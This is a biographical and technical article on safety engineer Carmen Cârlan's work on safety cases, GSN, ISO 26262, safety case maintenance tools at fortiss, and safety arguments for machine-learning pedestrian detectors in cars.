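# Carmen Cârlan: from the assurance of safety-critical systems to frontier AI safety cases

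## Education and first research in Munich and York, 2009 to 2015

Carmen Cârlan (also spelled Carlan) is a system safety engineer and researcher in Munich. She first worked on safety cases for embedded and automotive systems, and later on safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People who want to argue that these models are safe have borrowed the safety case from older industries, where she learned it.

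### Safety cases, GSN and ISO 26262

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It is a type of assurance case, which may also argue for security or other properties. The people who build or run a system normally write its safety case. Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York who later worked with Cârlan, described how this came about in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003). European regulators used to check whether companies complied with prescriptive codes, but later required developers and operators to argue that their systems were safe enough. In his lecture slides *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011), Kelly names some of the accidents behind the change: the Windscale nuclear accident, the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash. The industries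 concerned already had safety standards, but these were often lists of prescriptions.

An invented example shows how a safety case works. A car brakes by itself when it detects an obstacle, and the top claim is that this braking function is acceptably safe on public roads. The engineers have found two hazards: the car might brake hard with nothing in front of it and be hit from behind, or it might fail to brake when it should. Each hazard gets a sub-claim. For the first, the engineers claim that no single faulty sensor can trigger the brakes, and their evidence is a report of tests in which the controller rejected false signals. For the second, they claim that a backup circuit applies the brakes if the main one fails. Their evidence is brake tests with the main circuit disconnected and a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could still disable both circuits. The sub-claims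 support the top claim only if there is no third hazard, so the engineers must also assume, and should write down, that their list of hazards is complete.

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language for arguments of this kind. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club in Britain, defines six main elements.

| Element | Symbol | In the braking example |
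|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The braking function is acceptably safe on public roads |
| Strategy (a reasoning step) | Parallelogram | Argue over each hazard in turn |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Report of the false-signal tests |
| Context | Rounded box | The list of hazards |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The list of hazards is complete |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | Why the engineers chose to argue hazard by hazard |

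Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. The diagram may not contain loops, so a claim can never support itself, even indirectly. SCSC states that GSN only documents what an author asserts, and that readers must judge for themselves whether the support is adequate. The diagram helps them identify the specific step they doubt.

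York researchers devised GSN in the early 1990s. Before then, according to the University of York's *COM04 The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, engineers wrote their safety arguments almost entirely as running text, which was often unclear and badly structured. The York group first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme for analysing arguments. Its industrial partners needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the group combined Toulmin's ideas with the goal hierarchies that software engineers were beginning to use for requirements.

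Kelly shares credit for the notation with other researchers. He came to York as a research student in 1994, the year John McDermid published an early paper on the approach. The early papers lacked a fixed definition, and companies such as Rolls-Royce applied the notation inconsistently. Kelly's doctoral thesis, from the late 1990s, gave the symbols a clear meaning and set out a step-by-step method for building an argument with them. It became the standard citation for GSN. York wrote this account to demonstrate the impact of its own research, and the account's figure that 75% of British military aircraft have a GSN safety case comes from Adelard, a company that sells GSN software. Still, the wide adoption of the notation is hard to dispute.

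Kelly and McDermid also extended GSN to safety case patterns. A pattern is a reusable argument template whose blanks engineers fill in for a particular system. Kelly and McDermid write in *Safety Case Patterns* that they had seen the same ways of arguing recur across safety cases, especially within well-defined domains. The braking argument becomes a pattern if one replaces "the braking function" with a blank for any vehicle function, and the two hazards with a blank that the engineer fills once per hazard.

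ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, introduced a formal requirement for safety cases in the car industry. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), came out in November 2011, while Cârlan was a bachelor's student. Palin, Ward and colleagues explain in *ISO 26262 safety cases* (2011) that until then nobody formally required an explicit safety case for a car, and carmakers complied with a large body of regulation instead. The standard covers only hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, and the first edition applied only to passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), added trucks, buses and motorcycles.

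Engineers who follow ISO 26262 produce a long series of safety work products, which are documents or models such as a hazard list, a set of requirements or a system design. They rate each hazardous event by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people at risk could control it. They derive a safety goal from the rating, then requirements for the vehicle and its systems, and finally requirements for hardware and software. The safety case has to show that the requirements are complete and that evidence from the work products satisfies them.

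The standard contains no practical guidance on how to make that argument. Birch, Rivett and colleagues, in *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment* (2013), work through the example of an electric car that might accelerate by itself at low speed among pedestrians. The safety goal is that acceleration must not exceed what the driver asked for by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. They argue that this is safe enough because below this threshold the driver can still stop before hitting anyone. Birch and colleagues, most of them from the car industry, observe that companies do not typically write such reasoning down. A company will have its failure analysis, its requirements database and its test reports, but often no account of how they fit together, so the safety assessor has to infer it. Cârlan's first papers concern the same gap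 between the argument and the engineering.

### Studies and student posts

Cârlan studied computer science at the Technical University of Munich. In an interview for fortiss' *Scientists in focus*, she recalls that she started programming in the ninth grade, was not especially good at it, and spent the next summer holidays working on harder exercises. According to the same interview, she came to fortiss, a Munich research institute for software and systems engineering, in 2010, while still a student, after a friend who did research there told her about it.

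The business directory The Org has the fullest list of her early posts, in its entry *Carmen Carlan*. It lists her as a research assistant at fortiss from 2010 to 2012, adding features to the institute's design tool AutoFOCUS3. In 2013 she was a software engineering intern at IBM, where she administered Linux servers and configured OpenStack, a software platform for running cloud computing services. The Org also lists an external research assistantship at the University of York that year, on model-based safety cases, and a return to fortiss as a student assistant, again on AutoFOCUS3. The York post matters most for her later work because it was at the university where Kelly worked and on the subject of nearly everything she published in the next decade. There is no record of how long it lasted or how much of it she spent in York.

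Her graduation date is less certain. The Org gives 2009 to 2012 for her bachelor's degree and 2012 to 2014 for her master's, but Cârlan writes on her own site that she graduated in 2015. Her own account should carry more weight, and it fits other evidence. She joined the scientific staff of fortiss in 2015, and The SCSC Newsletter's *60 Seconds with … Carmen Carlan* (May 2024) credited her with nine years of work on the safe development of complex systems. The difference may just be the time between finishing a course and receiving the degree.

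### Safety cases inside a design tool

AutoFOCUS3, the tool Cârlan had worked on since her first student job, is fortiss's open-source platform for designing embedded systems, the computers built into cars, aircraft and machines. Engineers use it to build a system as a set of components that exchange signals. Hölzl and Feilkas, in *AutoFOCUS3* (2010), describe a modelling language with a precise meaning, including a notion of time, so that software can analyse a design as well as display it. Engineers can also describe the hardware and specify which component runs where. A later fortiss paper, *AutoFOCUS 3*, also describes support for requirements, with traces from each one to the parts of the software that meet it. The tool therefore already contained much of the material for a safety case, but not the argument.

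Her entry in fortiss' *Scientific publications* begins with two items from 2013, when she was still a master's student. One is *Model-Based Safety Cases in AutoFOCUS3* (2013), a tool demonstration by Kelly, Cârlan and Sebastian Voss, a fortiss researcher who co-authored all her publications up to 2015. According to the programme of ASSURE 2013's *1st International Workshop on Assurance Cases for Software-intensive Systems* (2013), the demonstration was scheduled for fifteen minutes on the morning of 19 May in San Francisco, directly after a team from NASA's Ames Research Center presented a tool for automating assurance cases.

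A model-based safety case is itself a model, built from typed elements, where many companies would use a text document or a drawing. If an engineer deletes a backup circuit from the design, a text document still mentions it, and the argument looks as good as before. In a shared tool, the claim can link to the component itself, so a reader can follow the link and a program can detect when the component has been removed. Such links were rare in the car industry. *A Pattern-based Approach towards Modular Safety Analysis and Argumentation*, another paper from Voss's circle, describes automotive safety cases as poorly integrated with architecture models and says that engineers reuse them ad hoc, losing knowledge and traceability.

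The second publication of 2013, *Towards Modular Certification using Integrated Model-Based Safety Cases* by Voss, Schätz and colleagues, went further by connecting argument and design in both directions. They use the claims of the safety case to guide the construction of the architecture. They also attach safety analyses to the relevant parts of the architecture and use the results as evidence in the argument. The analyses include fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and the consequences. "Modular" means that the argument is divided along the same lines as the system, so each part of the system has its own part of the argument. If a supplier replaces one component, engineers can in principle re-examine only that component's part of the argument, as long as whatever the other parts assume about it still holds.

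Bernhard Schätz, the second author, had already co-written a position paper on this subject with Braun, Philipps and colleagues while at the Technical University of Munich. *Model-Based Safety-Cases for Software-Intensive Systems* outlines an ideal model-based safety case, including explicit hypotheses about which defects a system may contain, and derives a list of open research problems from it.

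Voss, Schätz, Maged Khalil and Cârlan presented the modular certification paper in Saint Petersburg on 14 July 2013 at VeriSure, a workshop on how computer-aided verification fits into the wider job of assurance. The organisers (VeriSure, 2013) noted a mismatch between formal proofs, which are unconditional, and many safety claims, which are probabilities, such as the figure of 10⁻⁹ for certain aircraft software. In the braking example, a proof might establish that the controller, as modelled, never brakes without a signal from the sensor, but how often the sensor sends a false signal needs separate evidence. The paper addressed this by placing formal verification and statistical testing in one argument, where a reader can see which claim each supports.

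In April 2015, Voss, Cârlan, Schätz and Kelly took up the second of the two directions. *Safety Case Driven Model-Based Systems Construction* uses the safety case to guide the design. The work was part of Distributed MILS, a project on building dependable networked systems from components that different teams develop and assure separately. The engineer fills in the blanks of a safety case pattern to produce claims about a particular system. A model-to-model transformation, a program that reads one model and generates parts of another, then uses those claims to guide the architecture in AutoFOCUS3. In the braking example, the claim that a backup circuit takes over when the main one fails would add two circuits and a failure detector to the design model. The designer would then start from an architecture that already accounted for each safety claim.

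The method is attractive if the alternative is to finish the design first and then look for an argument that fits it. However, an architecture generated from a safety case will agree with that safety case even if the safety case is flawed. If the engineers overlooked a hazard, it will be missing from both the claims and the design. The method prevents disagreement between argument and design, but human reviewers must still answer the harder question of whether the argument is right. The researchers presented these early results at workshops. In the abstract of the 2013 paper, they promise to demonstrate that claims can guide design efficiently, but they give no figures for time saved or errors caught.

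Habli, Ibarra and Rivett, in *Model-Based Assurance for Justifying Automotive Functional Safety* (2010), had already used models to develop a traceable safety case for a car's air suspension. At York, Kelly also worked with Hawkins, Habli and colleagues on *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design*, which connects the assurance case to models of the design and the development process through an additional "weaving" model. The Munich group at fortiss chose to put the argument into the design tool itself, which links the two closely but ties the safety case to a single research tool.

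Engineers keep changing a system after arguing that it is safe, so its safety case has to be maintained. Kelly had worked on this problem at York in the late 1990s, and in 2015 Cârlan began a doctoral project on it at fortiss.

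## Research at fortiss on keeping safety cases up to date, 2015 to 2022

Alexander Pretschner, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, supervised Cârlan's doctorate, with Barbara Gallina of Mälardalen University in Sweden as second supervisor. On an undated page of her website that describes the doctorate as in progress, Cârlan writes that her research aims to streamline and automate safety assurance. Most of her research concerned how changes to a system affect its safety case.

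Kelly and McDermid had illustrated the problem in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* with an example from British railways. A buzzer sounds in the cab when a train passes a signal at danger, and the safety case assumes that the driver will react. If the buzzer sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking. The safety case then rests on a false assumption, even though nobody has altered the train.

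Kelly and McDermid divide the response into a damage phase and a recovery phase. In the damage phase, engineers mark the element that the change contradicts, then trace what depends on it. If operating data cast doubt on a fault tree, they also cast doubt on the claim that the fault tree supports, and perhaps on the claim above that. Kelly and McDermid call this the ripple effect. In the recovery phase, engineers repair the argument. A repair may damage another part of the argument, so they may have to repeat the process several times. Cârlan calls the damage phase change impact analysis, and the two phases together make up safety case maintenance.

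ISO 26262 and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, call for both steps. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, their 2021 review of the field, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima point out that neither standard explains how to carry out the steps, and that safety engineers do the work by hand. They cite an estimate that changing one line of code in an aircraft system costs about a million dollars and takes a year. The estimate comes from a software company's website and is weak evidence, but few engineers would dispute that the work is slow and easy to get wrong.

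### Evidence with gaps in it

Cârlan's first contribution after 2015 concerned the evidence that supports the argument in a safety case. According to the publication list at fortiss, she published a paper on bounded model checking with Daniel Ratiu and Bernhard Schätz in 2016. A bounded model checker is a program that explores every possible run of a piece of software up to a fixed limit, rather than a sample of runs as in testing, and reports any run that violates a stated property.

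On real code, the analysis is often feasible only if engineers make limiting assumptions about the software's environment. For the braking function of the previous section, they might have the checker assume that sensor readings always arrive in order. A successful result proves only that the controller never brakes on a single false signal under that assumption, so a safety case that cited the result without stating the assumption would claim too much.

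The 2016 paper offers a safety case pattern for this situation. The engineer writes down how the result is incomplete, treats each restriction as a gap in the grounds for confidence, and adds tests aimed at that gap. In the example, the tests would feed the controller readings in the wrong order. Cârlan, Ratiu and Schätz tried the approach on three safety-critical software components and described the experience as preliminary. Aiming tests at what the proof does not cover seems sensible, but the pattern helps only with restrictions the engineers have noticed.

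### ExplicitCase

The following year Cârlan returned to the link between argument and design. Cârlan, Barner and colleagues (2017) observed in *ExplicitCase* that existing tools for writing safety cases served safety experts, while technical engineers better understood how the system could fail. Their open-source tool, also called ExplicitCase, links the safety case to the system models in AutoFOCUS3, the fortiss design tool. A safety engineer can bring design information into the argument, and a designer can look up the safety reasons for a design choice before changing it. They evaluated the tool on a single project use case.

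In a 2019 paper, Cârlan, Vivek Nigam, Sebastian Voss and Alexandros Tsalidis extended ExplicitCase. When a designer deletes or modifies part of the system model, the tool identifies the claims that refer to that part, then the claims that depend on those. This automates much of Kelly and McDermid's damage phase. However, when Cârlan and colleagues rated ExplicitCase in their review, they noted that it raised false alarms and gave no guidance on repairing the argument. For instance, if a designer replaces a component with an equivalent one, the claims about it may still be true, but an engineer has to reread them to check. Engineers who get a warning after every edit might also start to dismiss the warnings.

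CrESt's *Checkable Safety Cases*, a project poster that lists Cârlan as its contact, names the same two weaknesses as gaps in the whole field. CrESt, short for Collaborative Embedded Systems, was a project of 22 industrial and academic partners with funding from the German research ministry. According to *Model-Based Engineering of Collaborative Embedded Systems* (Böhm, Broy and colleagues, 2021), one of its three main use cases was the vehicle platoon, a group of vehicles that drive close together at high speed to reduce air resistance and save fuel. The vehicles must communicate constantly to avoid hitting one another, and they join and leave while the platoon is moving. With so many changes to the system, it becomes hard to keep a safety case up to date by hand.

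### Checkable safety cases

A GSN diagram has a fixed set of symbols, but the text inside them is free, so software can tell that a box contains a claim but not what the claim is about. In 2020, Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues addressed this in *Checkable Safety Cases* by defining typed GSN elements for claims that recur in many safety cases. A "hazard mitigation" goal, for example, always claims that engineers have dealt with the risk from one hazard, and always links to that hazard in the hazard list. The list must also be a model, in which each hazard has its own entry with an identifier, a description and a risk rating. Claims that do not fit any type stay as ordinary text, which software does not check.

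CrESt applied the method to a platoon. The changes it considered included adding a new hazard, but it did not describe the hazard, so the hazards below are invented. The procedure comes from Cârlan and colleagues.

1. The hazard list for the platoon has two entries: the vehicle in front brakes harder than its follower can (H1), and an outside car cuts into the gap between two vehicles (H2).
2. The safety case contains a strategy of the type "argument over hazards", with a link to the whole list. Only goals that refer to a hazard may support this strategy. There are two of them, one for H1 and one for H2.
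3. An engineer realises that a vehicle might lose radio contact and keep following at the same short distance, and adds this to the list as H3.
4. The addition triggers a check. For the hazard list *L* and the strategy *s*, the software tests whether

   ∀*h* ∈ *L* ∃*g*: type(*g*) = hazard mitigation ∧ *s* → *g* ∧ link(*g*) = *h*

In words, every hazard in the list must have a hazard mitigation goal that supports the strategy and links to that hazard.
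5. H1 and H2 pass, but H3 fails, so the software warns the engineer that the argument does not cover it.
6. The engineer adds a goal for H3 and a safety requirement, perhaps that a vehicle must fall back to a longer distance when messages stop. The software then runs similar checks on the new requirement, which must have a claim that the system satisfies it and must trace back to the safety goal it serves.

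In a free-text safety case, the sentence "all identified hazards have been addressed" would have looked as valid after someone identified H3 as it did before. The typed version also indicates what kind of repair the engineer should make, which ExplicitCase did not.

Petrișor worked at the car supplier Continental, and another co-author, Hannes Schoenhaar, at Siemens. The paper's own worked example is a driver assistance system that steers a car through urban intersections. When a requirement is changed to refer to the "long range zone" instead of the "medium range zone", the software marks the earlier verification result as outdated, because the two zones need different sensing capabilities. Under ISO 26262, ratings from A to D set how strictly engineers must treat a risk. Engineers may divide a strict rating among independent components, and the software also checks whether they have divided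 it correctly.

In one example, the engineers delete the requirement to detect potholes and small objects because it hinders the system's performance. The software then warns that a claim in the safety case refers to a requirement that no longer exists. An engineer could clear the warning by deleting the claim too. The safety case would then have no broken links, but the car would no longer detect potholes. As with the 2015 design method, the documents can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

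FASTEN.Safe runs these checks. Cârlan and Ratiu (2020) had presented this open-source tool a month earlier, in *FASTEN.Safe*. It tests whether the argument is internally consistent, whether it agrees with the system models, and whether the system has a property that the safety case claims for it. For the last of these, it uses an external model checker. In their example, the claim is that an airbag inflates only after a collision. An engineer can start verifying such a claim from inside the safety case, and the result appears in the element that holds the evidence. Cârlan and Ratiu collected feedback from safety engineers in car projects, who valued the immediate warnings, but published no measurements of time saved or errors found.

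Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge three obstacles to using the method. It requires every safety work product to exist as a model, while many companies, especially those with older systems, keep theirs as plain text. The work products are often scattered across tools that do not give other software access to them. A company would also have to show that the checking tool is trustworthy enough for safety work.

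They had not yet automated checks for changes in the conditions under which the system operates, and they expected projects to avoid such changes because these can affect the entire argument. That expectation is hard to accept for a platoon, whose surroundings change all the time. In *Enhancing State-of-the-art Safety Case Patterns to Support Change Impact Analysis*, Cârlan and Gallina (2020) began to address this problem. Their patterns have explicit places for the properties of the operating context that engineers expect to change, so that a later analysis can find the claims that rely on those properties. They tried the patterns on a simplified airbag system.

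### The 2021 review

By then many research groups had proposed ways to automate safety case maintenance. Cârlan, Gallina and Liana Soima, a colleague at fortiss, compared these proposals in what they believed to be the first systematic literature review of the subject.

They covered publications from 2000 to 2020. They kept 13 publications from an earlier survey of safety case tools and added five that they already knew. They then searched the proceedings of ten conferences and their workshops by hand, and found 19 more publications and six new approaches. A keyword search of six databases added only three. Finally, they found another ten by snowballing, which means following citations from one paper to the next. They excluded work without peer review, work in languages other than English, and methods for other kinds of assurance case, such as security cases. Soima ran the searches, Cârlan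 reviewed the exclusions and the final selection, and Gallina checked the extracted data.

The result was 65 papers describing 26 approaches. The counts for the individual stages add up to fewer than 65, and Cârlan and colleagues do not explain the difference. They judged each approach by six criteria.

| Criterion | Result for the 26 approaches |
|---|---|
| Finds the elements that a change affects directly | 23 do; the other 3 regenerate the argument from patterns |
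| Follows the effect through the rest of the argument | 8 do, 15 do not; the question does not arise for the 3 that regenerate |
| Avoids false alarms | 17 are prone to them |
| Measures the size of the impact | 2 do |
| Gives guidance on updating the safety case | 9 give none |
| Has a software tool | 24 do |

Fifteen approaches therefore only mark the claim that refers to a changed component, and leave the engineer to work out what else depends on that claim. Two approaches measure the impact of a change. SANESAM calculates how the change affects the probability of failure, but only for hardware. The proposal for dynamic safety cases is to calculate how the change affects confidence in the argument, but it doesn't explain how.

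The approaches also gave little guidance on repairs. With seven of them, the engineer had to verify the system again after a change to the requirements or design, but got no advice on what to do if the new result was negative and had to handle that case by hand.

Cârlan and colleagues also looked at ten kinds of change, from a deleted component to a new verification result. To their knowledge, no approach handled a change in contextual assumptions, such as the assumption that a train driver reacts to the buzzer. This is slightly overstated, since elsewhere in the review they credit AMASS, a European platform for assurance work, with some support for such changes. An engineer must still check by hand every argument that depends on the changed assumption. The gap is serious because such a change may not appear in any design model.

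The reviewers were also rating their own work, since the 26 approaches include ExplicitCase and checkable safety cases, and Gallina had helped to develop AMASS. They judged ExplicitCase harshly, but found that checkable safety cases met five of the six criteria, a score matched only by SANESAM and dynamic safety cases. The rating for false alarms seems generous. The review lists checkable safety cases as free of them, but the method in the 2020 paper marks verification results as outdated after any change to the requirement or component concerned, and the paper leaves the question of which changes are harmless to future work. The review is also inconsistent about which changes the method covers. Its summary table includes changes to traceability links and risk ratings but omits modified requirements, while its text includes modified requirements but omits the other two.

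Cârlan and colleagues admit that they may have missed publications, misread approaches with little published detail, and let bias affect how they selected and classified the papers. They do not discuss as a separate problem that they rated their own methods. The broad findings probably still hold, since they concern the other approaches at least as much as their own, and the criticism that most methods raise too many alarms applies to ExplicitCase too.

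### Safety cases that change while the system runs

All of this assumes an engineer is there to read the warnings. A platoon or a group of robots may rearrange itself in operation, with no time for anyone to revise the argument. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) had proposed keeping a safety case in use throughout a system's life, so that engineers can manage safety proactively. It illustrated the idea with an aviation example and listed what a formal version would need. Habli, a York researcher, also presented the idea in a seminar at Gallina's university, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* (Mälardalen University, 2015).

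The 2021 review considers this proposal together with four other approaches to updating safety cases while the system operates. In these approaches, software adjusts the safety case using data from monitors in the running system. Cârlan and colleagues concluded that all five deal only with changes to certain configuration settings. None of them helps when engineers discover a new hazard or revise a requirement. Only dynamic safety cases trace the effect of a change through the argument, and they do so only to some extent. They found no tool for dynamic safety cases. Progress seems to have been slow, since Denney, Menzies and Pai still described their extension of safety cases to operational updates as ongoing work in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2023).

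Cârlan joined an attempt to make such updates practical for systems that rearrange themselves. Elham Mirzaei and Carsten Thomas, of the HTW Berlin university of applied sciences, had already worked on the idea, and they wrote *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (2022) with Cârlan and Gallina. Engineers cannot write a safety case in advance for every arrangement, because there may be thousands, so the four propose preparing the parts of the argument beforehand and letting software assemble them.

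They demonstrate it with two transport robots in a factory. Each robot builds a map of obstacles from three services: a distance sensor, a program that detects obstacles, and a program that draws the map. Engineers write a self-contained argument, or module, for each basic service, with its own evidence that the failure rate is low enough. A further module argues about the obstacle map as a whole. It contains no evidence of its own, only references to claims in the modules for the three services. If the robot cannot work without any one of them, and they fail independently, the failure rate of the whole is the sum of the three rates:

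λ(map) = λ(sensor) + λ(detection) + λ(drawing)

Suppose the first robot's distance sensor breaks, but the robot could use readings from the second robot's sensor. Software replaces the reference to the first sensor's module with a reference to the second's and adds up the rates again. It also checks that each module guarantees what the others assume about it. If everything holds, the arrangement becomes one of those the robots may choose. An earlier method, ENTRUST, verifies all the safety requirements again after each rearrangement, which Mirzaei and colleagues consider too slow for such systems.

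They calculate that choosing three services out of six gives 20 possible arrangements. But in their design an obstacle map needs one service of each of three kinds, with two options for each kind, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The correction does not weaken their argument, because the number still doubles with each added kind of service that has two options.

The 2022 paper mainly covers the work engineers do in advance. Mirzaei and colleagues extended FASTEN, the platform behind FASTEN.Safe, so that engineers can model the services and link the modules to them. They left the precise contracts between modules, and the automatic analysis of whether those contracts are compatible, for future work. They also assume that rearranging the services never invalidates the argument for a basic service. That is reasonable if the borrowed sensor works as well in its new role as in its old one. But if it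 was tested on a slow robot and now guides a faster one, the failure rate in its module may no longer apply, and the software would still add that rate to the sum.

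## Safety arguments for machine learning in vehicles, 2020 to 2022

While Cârlan was developing checkable safety cases, she also worked on safety arguments for machine learning, where engineers train a component on data instead of writing its rules. The main example was the pedestrian detector, the part of an automated car that finds people in camera images.

### Why a trained component is hard to argue for

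A pedestrian detector is usually a deep neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers give it images with the pedestrians marked, and a training procedure adjusts the values until the output mostly matches the marks. Engineers use training because nobody can describe in pixels how a pedestrian looks in every pose, coat and kind of light. But a safety case normally links a hazard to a requirement, and the requirement to the part of the system that meets it. Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, point out that a neural network has no explicit requirements specification. Its requirements are implicit in the training data, so engineers cannot trace one to a particular part of the network as they could to a unit of ordinary code.

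The evidence is different too. Engineers can sometimes prove that a hand-written controller never brakes on a single false signal, but with a detector they mostly have to count mistakes on test images. Suppose a detector finds all 300 pedestrians in a test. One that misses 1% of pedestrians would find all 300 only about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 1%. This holds only if the 300 are independent and typical of the people the car will meet. In *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, Gauerhof (2024) trained and evaluated a detector on about 82,000 images, but these came from only 346 video clips, and neighbouring frames of a clip show mostly the same people.

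Lydia Gauerhof, a Bosch researcher who later worked with Cârlan, also objects to how machine-learning researchers measure progress. They compare a new method with its rivals on a benchmark, but even the best method may not be good enough for a car, and a method with a lower average score may be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

Retraining causes a further problem because it can alter every value in the network. According to *Transfer Assurance*, a paper on retrained components, engineers may be unable to predict how even small changes in the data will affect the model, and current practice would require a full reassessment and a new safety case. For example, if engineers add night-time images because a detector misses people at night, the new version might do worse by day.

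ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, but a detector can miss a pedestrian while everything in the car works as designed. ISO 21448, first issued in 2019 as a preliminary specification, covers such cases. Engineers call it SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with performance limitations that become dangerous under particular triggering conditions, and with reasonably foreseeable misuse. One of Gauerhof's examples seems to involve both. Tesla's Autopilot misclassified a truck with a white tarpaulin that was crossing the road. Autopilot was only an assistance system, but the driver was not steering and died in the crash.

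A pedestrian detector can miss a person, whom the car may then hit, or report a person who is not there, which may make the car brake suddenly and another vehicle run into it. SOTIF gives engineers terms for analysing such errors, but Gauerhof notes that neither SOTIF nor ISO 26262 explicitly states how to ensure that a learned function is safe.

### KI Absicherung

The German car industry took up this problem in KI Absicherung (roughly "AI assurance"), a project that ran from July 2019 to June 2022. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, it had 24 partners, led by Volkswagen, and a budget of €41 million, including €19.2 million from the German economics ministry. The partners wanted the industry to agree on a method for arguing that an AI function is safe, and used pedestrian detection as the test case. fortiss' *KI Absicherung* lists the institute's contributions,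 including safety requirements, a safety argument and robustness tests for the neural network.

Cârlan says she identified hazards, worked out safety requirements for the whole system and for its machine-learning part, developed the system architecture and built the system-level safety argument. In her interview with fortiss, she also mentions safety work on two autonomous driving systems, one of which became the running example in her dissertation.

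These tasks depend on each other. *KI Absicherung*, the German Aerospace Center's final report on its part in the project (Gimm and Schicktanz 2022), gives an example of a safety goal: the function detects every relevant pedestrian early enough for the car to swerve or brake. Engineers then have to decide how early that is, what error rate they can accept, and how much of the goal the network itself should achieve. The partners assumed it would be hard to argue that an AI function was safe without additional measures. The architecture in *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, which Hüger (2021) presented for Volkswagen, therefore surrounds the network with a monitor and a plausibility check. If the check catches some of the network's errors, the requirement on the network can be less strict, provided the check does not fail on the same images.

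The partners also drew up a list of typical weaknesses of neural networks, which they called safety concerns. One is brittleness, meaning that a small disturbance in an image can lead to a wrong output. Hüger describes how the partners dealt with it:

1. They set a requirement that the network must keep performing well under reasonable disturbances.
2. They trained it with AugMix, a method that mixes distorted versions of the training images.
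3. They measured its performance on 14 kinds of image corruption that it had not met in training.
4. They used the result as evidence in the safety case that the training method works.

The project developed and evaluated about 80 such mechanisms. Each developer worked with a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy" to prepare a metric, a test strategy and a small GSN argument for each mechanism. This was a sensible way to make machine-learning specialists state what their results were supposed to prove. However, good results on 14 kinds of corruption do not guarantee good results on other kinds.

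Much of the evidence also came from computer-generated images. Gimm and Schicktanz describe the project's synthetic dataset as a prototype for judging whether such images can replace real ones, so a low error rate on it is weak evidence of performance on real roads until someone answers that question. They add that the partners did not aim to deliver a complete safety proof for any particular detector.

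### A pattern and a process

In September 2020, Cârlan published *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components* with her fortiss colleague Ernest Wozniak, Esra Acar-Celik, and Henrik Putzer of cogitron. They started from a gap in ISO 26262, which describes how to develop hardware and software that meet their safety requirements but does not cover machine learning.

The pattern supplies an argument for the claim that a machine-learning component correctly implements the safety requirements assigned to it. It forms part of a wider approach to automotive safety cases, and the four demonstrated it on a pedestrian avoidance system. For such a system, the claims might run as follows (the wording and figures are invented):

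1. The pedestrian avoidance system is acceptably safe at urban junctions.
2. The car brakes in time for any pedestrian who crosses in front of it.
3. The detector reports pedestrians within 40 metres of the car, and misses at most 5% of them in any single image.
4. The trained network correctly implements this requirement.

The first three claims would be much the same if programmers had written the detector by hand. The fourth needs evidence about both the network and its data. Gauerhof's thesis names six properties that are useful here. The claims in the table are again invented.

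| Property | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Performance | The network misses at most 5% of pedestrians within 40 metres |
| Robustness | It stays within this limit in rain or with a dirty lens |
| Accuracy of the data | The marks in the images are in the right places, and no pedestrian lacks one |
| Balance | Children and wheelchair users appear often enough for the network to learn to detect them |
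| Relevance | The images resemble those that this car's camera will record |
| Completeness | The images cover all the weather and lighting in which the car will drive |

Completeness is probably the hardest to support, because nobody can list everything a car might meet on a public road. Good data do not guarantee a good network, so claims about data cannot replace claims about performance.

Researchers disagreed about how much of this was new. Putzer and Wozniak discuss an analysis in which Rick Salay and colleagues examined 34 software development methods in ISO 26262 and found that engineers could apply most of them to machine learning and would need to adapt seven. On that view, a neural network is an unusual piece of software. Putzer and Wozniak accept that networks run as software, but argue that choosing and training one requires different skills and tools from programming, and loses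 the link between requirement and code. They therefore treat AI as a third kind of technology beside hardware and software, with its own development process.

They call such a process an AI blueprint, a template for developing one type of AI component, such as a neural network that learns from labelled examples. Engineers start with the requirements and a rating of how well the component must perform, and should finish with the trained component and a confidence value, λ_AI. Putzer and Wozniak compare this to the value λ that ISO 26262 uses for hardware. They left the method of calculating λ_AI to later work.

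The analogy with hardware is limited because hardware parts fail at random, whereas a trained network will normally make the same mistake whenever it receives the same image. How often the network fails on the road therefore depends on how often it receives images that it gets wrong, and engineers cannot learn that from the network alone.

*AI-Blueprint for Deep Neural Networks* (Wozniak, Putzer and Cârlan, 2021) describes such a process in more detail. It sets out methods and metrics that engineers should use in each phase of development to gain confidence that the finished system is trustworthy. The blueprint complements the pattern because a defined process produces the evidence the argument needs. But a team can follow every phase and still train a poor detector, so a record of the process is weaker evidence than a test of the detector itself.

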